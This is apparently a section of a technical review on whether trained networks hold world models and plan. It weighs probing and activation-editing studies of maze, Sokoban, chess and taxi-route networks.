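Ulisse Mini and colleagues edited a navigation agent's activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The agent, taken from Langosco and colleagues' research on goal misgeneralization, had learned to find cheese in a maze. Eleven of its channels, each a grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze, tracked where the cheese was. By changing those channels, the researchers could make the agent head for other places, though their control was only partial. These edits moved the agent's apparent target, which is one part of the state, without changing the walls.

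In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited transformers' internal representations of the connections between maze cells. Each transformer received a text listing every pair of connected cells, a start and a target, and had to write out the path. Two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, differed mainly in how they encoded the position of each item in the text. Stan solved 96.6% of the mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

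Attention heads in the first layer of each network combined information about the two cells of a connection at the semicolon that followed them in the text. To isolate each connection, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Terry represented each connection with one feature, while Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one that was much the same for all of them.

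Switching on a feature is like adding a connection to the maze, and setting it to zero is like removing one. The researchers made each change in 200 mazes and checked whether the network then wrote the path that suited the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them, but this comparison is informative only for Terry. Every removal failed for Stan because those tests began with a longer list of connections than Stan had seen in training, and it couldn't solve such mazes even without an edit. Adding connections worked for Stan in 35% of cases, although describing the same extra connections in text would have made it fail.

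These edits most resemble the one on the nine-cell grid, where somebody deleted a connection from the planner's map. Connections determine where each move can lead, so the networks represent part of the dynamics and use it. But the text states every connection, so the networks only had to store this information, not discover it. The edits also don't show whether either network compares possible paths before it starts writing.

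### What an edit can establish

Information can be readable from a network without affecting what it does, as may have been true of the boards decoded from the chess networks in the section on adversarial games. The best test is to edit the information and see whether the output changes in the right way, as it did in Othello-GPT. A failed edit is harder to interpret. Earlier attempts to edit maze networks with linear probes had limited success, and Spies and colleagues think this was because of Stan's two-part code, in which pushing in a single direction also disturbed the feature common to all connections.

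Edits may produce activations that no real input would, so the resulting output may not show how the network normally works. Chawla and colleagues warn that editing all eight layers at once, as they and Nanda and colleagues did, may be more intervention than is needed. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the network's moves changed. They suggest that later layers may still use information from unedited ones, or that the network may undo the edit.

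In a thousand different cases, editing the network's activations produced almost exactly the legal moves for the edited board. An edit that merely disrupted the network should have made its moves worse, so this is strong evidence that the decoded board is connected to the moves. It doesn't show how often the network relies on this connection without edits, and the late-game shortcuts in Othello-GPT are a reason for doubt. Activation patching helps with this problem because it takes its replacement activations from a real run, although the combination of old and new activations may still be unnatural.

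Richens and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that this method risks circular reasoning. Researchers conclude that a network has a world model because its behavior changes appropriately when they alter that model. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming the network copes well with interventions. By the theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that copes well with enough interventions must already have a causal model.

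I think this objection is wrong to treat consistent responses as an assumption, because Li and colleagues tested for them. They counted Othello-GPT's errors, and the count could have stayed near 2.7 instead of falling to 0.12. Most of Stan's added connections did fail to change its path correctly. If consistent responses imply a causal model, observing them is evidence for one. The theorem also concerns changes to the environment that the agent knows about, so it doesn't directly cover edits to activations.

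The objection is stronger when researchers interpret a failure. A network with an accurate model might use it badly and respond to edits inconsistently. Concluding that it has no model would mean assuming that networks always act sensibly on what they represent. Richens and colleagues' own method has a similar limitation. They concede that when an agent plans poorly, a probe may find knowledge that their method misses.

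Using simple probes and comparing against untrained networks reduces doubt about whether a world model is in the network or in the probe, but researchers still choose what to look for. Othello-GPT's board state was hard to decode until researchers labeled pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and nobody knows what else probes would find with a better choice of labels.

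## Evidence of planning in Sokoban and chess networks

Othello-GPT's internal board represents the current position. A network that plans must also represent moves it hasn't made yet and use them to choose its next move. The most detailed evidence of this comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The character can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

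### An agent that does better when it waits

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version in the studies below has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid of activations laid out like the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels and placing boxes and a small penalty for every step.

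The behavior of DRC agents suggested planning before anyone examined their internals. Bush and colleagues note that these agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero plans with an explicit model. They also benefit from extra time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move.

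Bush and colleagues examined this effect with specially built levels. The agent starts next to a box, beside a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target seals the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end, even though the move looks like progress. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra time with corridors of 2 squares, two extra steps of waiting with corridors of 10, and three with corridors of 14.

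These results can't show whether the agent plans. A search that works back from the end of the corridor would take longer in a longer corridor, but so would a simple rule against blocking corridors that contain a box, because the network can pass information only a few squares per tick.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it later in the level and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction takes one of five values, the four directions or "never". The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished the level.

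Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square in question. Comparison probes trained on the raw observation of the same square did far worse. Adding the eight neighboring squares as input helped the comparison probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes. The network had evidently already moved the relevant information to the right square.

These probes predict the agent's behavior, but an agent with fixed habits would be predictable too. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those ticks even though nothing on the board had changed, so the network was still computing its future actions.

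When drawn on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. In hand-built levels, some routes grew forward from a box and others grew backward from a target, often several at once. Some routes first ran through a corridor the agent couldn't use because it couldn't get behind the box, then changed to a longer way around. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target, and one later switched to a different target. These changes look like the evaluation that Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. But they come from five selected examples of each kind, so they don't show how often the network revises a bad plan.

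Other investigators have partly reproduced the findings, and those investigators were AI systems. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question but not the answers, and the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings on average, though they missed the two-way growth of routes. (Chung worked on both studies.)

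### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues edited these routes to test whether the agent follows them. They built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. As in the Othello experiments, they added a probe's vector to the activations. They shifted the activations for squares on the short route toward "never", and those for one square toward the direction that leads into the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each type, with the rate for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

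| What the edit redirects | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between directions. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The best evidence is therefore the box edit in the third layer, where the probe's directions usually worked and random directions almost never did.

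The researchers also ran a version of the detour test, in which they added a wall across a box's planned route after the agent's first step. In all five examples they show, the decoded route changed to go around the wall. This test is less demanding than the one with the new wall in the nine-cell grid, because the Sokoban agent sees every wall and trained on levels with many different layouts. An agent with no stored plan might also get around the wall by treating the altered level as a new one. Still, the examples show that the network can change a route it has already formed.

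When the researchers instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may stop searching for a better route once it has a complete one. Sutton and Barto's planners also missed a shortcut, but their models didn't contain it, whereas this network's input showed the opening.

Bush and colleagues report further evidence from a different kind of network in Sokoban and from a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban suits the DRC design unusually well because a grid of activations can serve directly as a map of the board.

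### How the routes grow

Taufeeque and colleagues went on to study the weights of another DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes, because individual channels stand for particular moves. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, the "down" channels are active at the two squares from which the box will go down, and the "right" channels at the two squares from which it will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

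The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 random path channels. Long-term information in the path channels therefore matters much more for solving puzzles than long-term information in the other channels.

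Editing the channels also worked better than editing along probe directions. Edits to the box channels made the agent take an alternative action the researchers had chosen 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe of box movements. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

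The weights between channels form small grids called kernels, and the network applies the same kernel at every square. Together they build a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent switch on a few path activations beside them.
2. A forward kernel for "right" copies activation to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel copies it to the square on the left, from which the box would have come. Weaker kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channels to another's.
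3. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from growing through them.
4. The extension kernels also carry negative values along a route, which erases parts that lead nowhere.
5. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other until the strongest wins.

The kernels in step 2 encode how a push changes a box's position, so they are part of a transition function. Like the grid planner's 12 connections, they stay the same in every level, so a probe for the current state of the board would never detect them.

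In one level with a dead end, a route grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction, where it can continue straight up or turn left. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so it continues up. It soon meets a wall, turns, and runs into another wall. The channel becomes strongly negative there, and the negative value spreads back along the route and weakens it at the junction. The left turn is then stronger, so the route grows that way until it meets another route coming from the box, which completes the plan.

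Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values at the second wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, in cases where part of a route had faded just after the value at a neighboring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as choosing between routes.

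Their account also helped them repair a failure. The network, trained on 10×10 boards, could solve zigzag levels of up to 15×15, but on larger ones the activations faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25. This supports their account of how routes grow, since a wrong account would have been unlikely to lead to the fix.

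The network usually picks shorter routes, which earn more reward because each step is penalized. It picks them because routes grow a little at each tick and a short one tends to connect first, not because it compares their total lengths. When the researchers gave the network two partly built routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

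Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and extension kernels. Much remains unexplained, including what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The account of the kernels also mainly covers where a box can go, so it doesn't fully explain how the network rules out a route when the agent can't get behind the box.

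### A chess network with its search removed

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally searches ahead, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies only the network that suggests moves, with the search removed. The network picks a move from a single position in one pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It was trained on games in which an earlier version used search, so it could have learned either to look ahead or to recognize the kinds of move that a search tends to favor.

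Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions where recognizing familiar patterns would not be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network failed to solve, since it might not represent the right continuation. That left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players.

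Activation patching also needs a second position to take activations from. To find one, the researchers made many small random changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept changes that strongly affected the main network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change should alter whatever the main network does that the weaker one can't.

The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the square they had changed and the square where the first move lands. This effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about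 37%. In the example, the network's choice of a knight move to g6 depends heavily on information stored at h4, where the rook will go two moves later.

One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that one connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

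Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is by a rook, the rook heads might compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers tested this by blocking the flow of information out of that square in the heads for the matching piece. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect. These results suggest that the network represents part of the dynamics of chess and applies it to a position that isn't on the board yet.

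Finally, a simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

These results are consistent with each other, but they don't rule out every heuristic. The selection of puzzles excluded only patterns that the weaker network had learned. A stronger network may have learned more, including one for sacrificing a knight when a rook can then give checkmate on a nearby file. Such a pattern would also make h4 important. The piece heads are the best evidence against this explanation, because they seem to be a general mechanism that the network applies to a future square. But the same heads probably also help detect ordinary attacks on the current board.

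The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines.

### Longer lines and alternatives

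*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a chess network looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves of a puzzle. Patching showed that activations at the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of first move in many puzzles. A probe identified the seventh move's square more often than a probe on an untrained network did, but its accuracy was low.

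The effects depended strongly on the pattern of captures. The fifth move had a strong effect when the first two moves landed on one square, the next two on another, and the fifth on a third, but almost none when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square instead. The head that carries information back to the first move was most important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while a different head was more active in the others. A general search procedure wouldn't need such specialized parts. But the same patterns seem to apply both at the start of a line and later in it, so the network hasn't learned a separate rule for each depth.

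To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the *third* move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the *first* move of the other line. A player comparing two plans would similarly favor one after finding a flaw in the other.

This is the closest that the chess evidence comes to answering the fourth question from the start of this reference, whether the system compares courses of action. But the network's probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening the case for one move automatically helps its rivals. Two separate pattern detectors, each arguing for its own move, could produce the same result. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. (A later section covers chess solutions that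 a network appears to find and then override.)

### Foraging agents and a language model in a grid

Other recent studies describe planning from less direct evidence. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used model-free learning to train recurrent networks to survive in ForageWorld, a 96×96 world. The agents see only a small area around them and have to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out where they have eaten.

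In new worlds, the agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators. Either planning or a simple points total could produce these choices, as with the object preferences in Brown and Young's mazes.

A linear decoder could also estimate an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future from its current activations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat this as a sign of planning, but a simpler explanation is that the decoder reads the agent's present position and makes a fair guess about its future one from that. For example, an agent at the eastern edge of the world will probably be farther west 100 steps later, whether or not it plans to move west.

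Even that information depended on training the agents to report their own position, in addition to training them on reward. Without this extra training, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large worlds. Reward alone therefore didn't lead the agents to represent their position, and the researchers had trained them on part of a world model. The researchers also report no edits comparable to those in Sokoban, so the study doesn't establish that the decoded positions guide behavior.

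*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that moved through grids described in text. A nonlinear probe correctly identified a cell's contents about 70% to 75% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average but recovered the walls poorly. The probe also received each cell's coordinates, so it could have learned where walls usually are.

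The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. This is suggestive, but the real grid generally predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Agreement improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and goal, but this was inevitable because more moves then counted as correct.

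They also tried to decode whole sequences of moves. Just before the model gave its answer, a decoder identified the next move 66.5% of the time. By then the model had finished its written reasoning, so it may already have chosen that move. Before the reasoning began, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes contain straight stretches, so repeating one likely direction five times should beat it.

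Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching one layer at the places where they had trained their probes had no effect. The map's information may be spread over many layers, so these results don't establish whether the model uses the map to choose its moves.

One behavioral result suggests that the model uses a heuristic alongside any planning it does. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

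### Is it still planning if local rules carry it out?

Each kernel in the Sokoban network is a simple rule. One is roughly "if a box is going right from here, mark the next square on the right too". No single kernel computes anything beyond one push, so each resembles a heuristic. This raises the question of whether the network plans or only applies many heuristics.

The *heuristics hypothesis* holds that a trained network is just a large collection of simple learned rules, several in each layer, whose outputs feed the rules in later layers. The local rules that help Othello-GPT work out its board fit this description. Supporters hope that people will be able to understand the rules behind any particular output, even if nobody can list all the rules in a large network.

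This hypothesis rules out almost nothing, because any computation breaks down into simple steps. A conventional chess program searches, even though it runs on logic gates that follow trivial rules. Supporters can answer that long chains of heuristics may well add up to reasoning, but then the hypothesis no longer conflicts with the claim that a network plans. To make predictions, it would have to set limits, for instance on how many other rules each rule can depend on. The hypothesis also doesn't justify the hope that people could understand the resulting network, since a whole computer is hard to understand even though its logic gates are simple.

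Whether local rules amount to planning depends on how they are organized and what the network does with their results. The planner on the nine-cell grid could find a shortest route by marking the cells next to the goal, then the cells next to those, and so on. This is plainly planning, even though each step is a local rule. The Sokoban kernels work in a similar way. The network applies the same few rules to every level, so it can assemble routes it has never used. The intermediate results represent pushes that haven't happened. Competing routes can coexist until one suppresses the other, and the agent follows the one that remains.

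Some of this reuse comes from the network's architecture rather than its training. A convolutional network has to apply the same kernel at every square, while a transformer can learn a different rule for each square, as Othello-GPT partly did. Local rules may therefore be much less general in networks that aren't convolutional.

The network's comparison of routes counts as planning under the definition used here, though its standard is crude. It selects the most strongly activated route, and a route's activation depends on a predicted consequence, namely whether the route connects a box to a target without hitting a wall. A stricter critic could object that planning means scoring complete plans by their outcomes, and that selecting the strongest activation falls short of this. The experiment with the 13-square route supports that objection.

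Taufeeque and colleagues make the bolder claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They liken the path activations to an internal value function that ignores route length, although the training reward penalizes every step. If they are right, the network is a trained planner whose internal objective differs harmlessly from its reward. There is strong evidence for search but weaker evidence for an explicit objective, because the same activations both make up the plan and determine which plan is chosen, and nobody has found a separate representation of the objective.

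Leela is harder to classify. Its piece heads look like reusable rules for working out consequences, but its dependence on particular patterns of captures looks more like a large collection of special cases. To settle the question, researchers would probably need to trace how the weights produce and compare two lines of play, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for routes in Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a precise description of how the network's look-ahead works.

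## Two cases where behavior and internals disagree

The Sokoban network usually carries out the plan that researchers can read from its activations. In two other networks, the internals suggest more ability than the behavior does. One contains a good map of Manhattan but directs taxis down streets that don't exist. In the other, the chess network Leela, earlier layers sometimes favor a winning move that the final output does not.

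### The map inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues concluded from the routes their taxi networks produced that even the best network, trained on random walks, was far from recovering the street map. Routes alone can't show whether a network has a bad map or tracks its position poorly, so *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the same network's activations.

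They first tried to read the taxi's position from one layer's activations. For each intersection, they averaged these activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction representing that intersection. They then located the taxi by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. On new rides, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

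Next, the researchers tested whether the network uses this position. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should go north. From the intersection one block west of the destination, it should go east. They subtracted the first intersection's direction from the activations, added the second's, and checked whether the network now chose east. Such edits worked in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. In a sample of 200 cases, the edit succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections.

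The network therefore represents the state and uses it. Beckmann and colleagues looked for the dynamics, meaning where each street leads, in two ways:

- They inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the network a move, and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets.
- They trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the current activations. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right 89.2% of the time.

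The first test has the lower score but is the stronger evidence, because the network itself makes the update, while in the second test the probe may compute part of it. The first test also comes close to checking Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition that an internal prediction must match what happens when the world itself changes.

Beckmann and colleagues still prefer the probe for comparing networks because the first test supplies only one earlier position, while the network normally uses many. In a smaller network they followed through training, scores on the first test fell even as the driving improved. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a street map in the smaller networks comes mostly from the probe.

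The network keeps track of its position by reading its own earlier estimates. When the researchers erased those estimates on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of the decoded position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept only the last six estimates, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the record of past moves instead made almost no difference. Othello-GPT, by contrast, computes its board from the whole list of moves.

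### A compass instead of a route

Reaching a destination takes more than a map of legal turns, so the network uses what the researchers call a *goal compass*, a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to the destination. The decoded bearing had a median error of 18°. When the researchers set the compass to a bearing of their choice, the taxi headed that way for the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18°.

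Without the compass, the share of rides reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random pair of directions had almost no effect. So the position signal makes legal turns more likely, and the compass selects the ones that lead roughly toward the destination.

This is how a driver could pass the detour test without comparing routes, and it resembles how Fang and Rajan's transformer crossed an open grid. The compass counts as a heuristic here because it maps a bearing to a move without predicting where the move leads. The network has a world model but chooses its moves with a heuristic, and all of these findings can be explained without planning.

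The network also takes roundabout routes, like those in its training data. The researchers cut its average successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible length by adjusting a single direction in the activations, although slightly fewer rides then reached the destination. The roundabout routes are therefore poor evidence that the network's internal map is bad.

### How a good map produces an illegal turn

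The network has to represent about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 activations per layer, and it packs most of this information into only 244 dimensions. The intersections' directions can't all be perpendicular in such a small space, so they overlap. Researchers call it *superposition* when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

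On average, the angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor's is about 48°, which has a cosine of 0.67. A signal of strength 500 for the true intersection therefore also registers as about 335 for that neighbor. Noise would have to add another 165 for the neighbor to look like the taxi's location. If the true signal drops to 250, the neighbor registers about 167, and noise only has to add 83.

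Mistaking one intersection for another is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The next turn will probably be legal anyway, and the memory of earlier positions can correct the mistake. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% were closest to their own group's average. But each average includes the intersection being tested, which makes small groups look tighter than they are. More simply, 61% of intersections have a nearest neighbor with exactly the same legal moves.

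Vafa, Chang and colleagues took this kind of grouping as a sign that a network had failed to capture the true state, but the taxi network can distinguish the intersections it groups together.

The position signal gets weaker on unfamiliar trips. Rides like those in training started a median of 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the network's map. On these long trips, a wandering taxi may have made 60 moves and still have 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training and 5.4% on the long trips, but 57.4% of the long trips' illegal moves occurred in them.

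Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the position signal just before each move. They then removed the noise, keeping only the signal for the true intersection, and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared.

| State of the position signal | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 25% | 80% |
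| The right intersection is strongest, but others still promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| The signal is noisy, and the network is inclined to give up and stop | 16% | 74% |

These results largely settle the question that the routes left open. The network usually behaves as if it has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position. The errors cluster on long trips, which may be why the map drawn from the network's routes looked so much worse than one drawn from correct routes with random errors added.

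The compression test, which the network failed about half the time, also needs a new interpretation, because it seems mostly to measure whether the network can stay on track through a long continuation. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. The decoded position was correct after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

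### Telling the network where it is

If weak position signals cause the errors, strengthening those signals should reduce them. The researchers added the direction for the true intersection to the activations after every move and repeated the tests, using the harsher kind of detour at about three quarters of the steps.

| Test | Unedited | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
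| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the failures on long trips but less than a quarter of those in the detour test. Some detour failures have another cause. In a larger run without the repair, 10.7% of rides ended because the network stopped in the wrong place, and correct information about its position might not prevent that.

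The researchers found the true position by following the taxi on the real map, so the repair gave the network information from outside. The result shows that the network's later layers could use that information, but not that the network already had it. In the second row of the table of illegal moves, the correct intersection was still the strongest, so the network had the right answer but didn't follow it cleanly. In the third row, the network had lost its position, and the repair supplied it.

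### Networks that really do have poor maps

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same internal tests on the two taxi networks trained on shortest routes and on two smaller random-walk networks from another study. One of the smaller networks was also trained on an objective called next-latent prediction.

| Training | Intersections decodable | Position edits work | Street transitions recovered | Detour trips completed |
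|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller network, next-latent | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The conclusion that a network's map is incoherent fits the first two networks much better than the third. The first two do encode roughly which direction the goal is in, but they encode little about the streets in between.

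The 12.7% makes the first network look worse than it is, because it depends on how the researchers read the position. An ordinary linear probe located the taxi 92.3% of the time in that network, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But edits to the position succeeded only 20.5% of the time with directions taken from the probe, compared with 35.5% for the averaging method. The network holds more information about the taxi's position than the table suggests, but it isn't clear that it uses the extra information. The low scores for street transitions are better evidence of a poor map, though those probes also had trouble reading the current position.

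The two smaller random-walk networks have maps about as good as the large one's, but they complete more detour trips. On long trips, they lose their position on 0.56% and 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the large network. They also went through the training data six times, while the large network went through it once, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

After 10,000 of 300,000 training updates, a small network represented the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, but it finished only 48.5% of long trips without an illegal move. It learned the legal moves at each kind of intersection well before it could reliably tell which intersection it had reached.

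### Training a network to predict its own next state

Next-latent prediction comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A transformer can look back at any earlier move whenever it needs to, so ordinary training gives it little reason to keep a compact summary of its situation. Teoh and colleagues add a small second network, f, and train the pair so that

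f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁,

where hₜ stands for the transformer's final-layer activations at step t and xₜ₊₁ is the next move. The transformer now has a reason to represent its situation in a form that changes predictably with each move. The researchers no longer need f once training ends, unless they want to use it to speed up the transformer's output.

They prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-move prediction are both perfect, hₜ contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The probabilities for the next move come from hₜ, f then gives the next activations, and these two steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. If hₜ lacked any of this information, some later prediction would be wrong.

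In the taxi task, the extra objective raised the share of legal trips between unfamiliar pairs of places from 97.0% to 98.7%. With random detours at three quarters of the steps, it raised the share from 85% to 95%. But a network trained to predict several future moves at once, with no objective for its activations, also reached 95% with detours. Both methods used an eight-step horizon in training, so the longer horizon may explain most of the gain with detours.

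In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, next-latent training seems to affect mainly the internal map. It raised the recovery of street transitions from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the completion of detour trips only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The improvement in recovery is not surprising, because the street probe and f perform almost the same task. The kind of training route affected both the map and the driving far more than the objective did.

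### Chess solutions that disappear

Leela's network has 15 layers, and its output step turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each move. The *logit lens* applies that output step to an earlier layer to show what the network would output if it stopped there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gives implausible results for some language models, and that its results can be hard to interpret because features may be represented differently from layer to layer.

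In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the lens to Leela by letting the later layers rescale the activations but not add to them. To check that the lens's outputs were meaningful, they had the layers play chess against each other. The ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last, and the complete network reached 2,268. The lens therefore seems to work in Leela, and the last layer clearly improves play a lot in general.

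The researchers then chose puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had in their study of look-ahead. The complete network solved 23,601 of these. In another 8,648, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten puzzles*, the right first move was the top choice in some earlier layer but not in the output. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network instead played a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

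The model may never have worked out the solutions to some of these puzzles. Early layers tend to rank captures and checks highly, and these make up more than three quarters of the solutions, so an early layer could pick the right move because of this bias alone. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. Only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, remained at that point, so these cases are hard to dismiss as early guesses.

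"Forgotten" also overstates the typical change. The median probability of the right move fell from 26% after the second-to-last layer to 16% in the output. The network usually favored the right move only weakly or not at all even before the last layer lowered its probability.

To test whether look-ahead produced those preferences, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. The square where the third move would land still affected the first move, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

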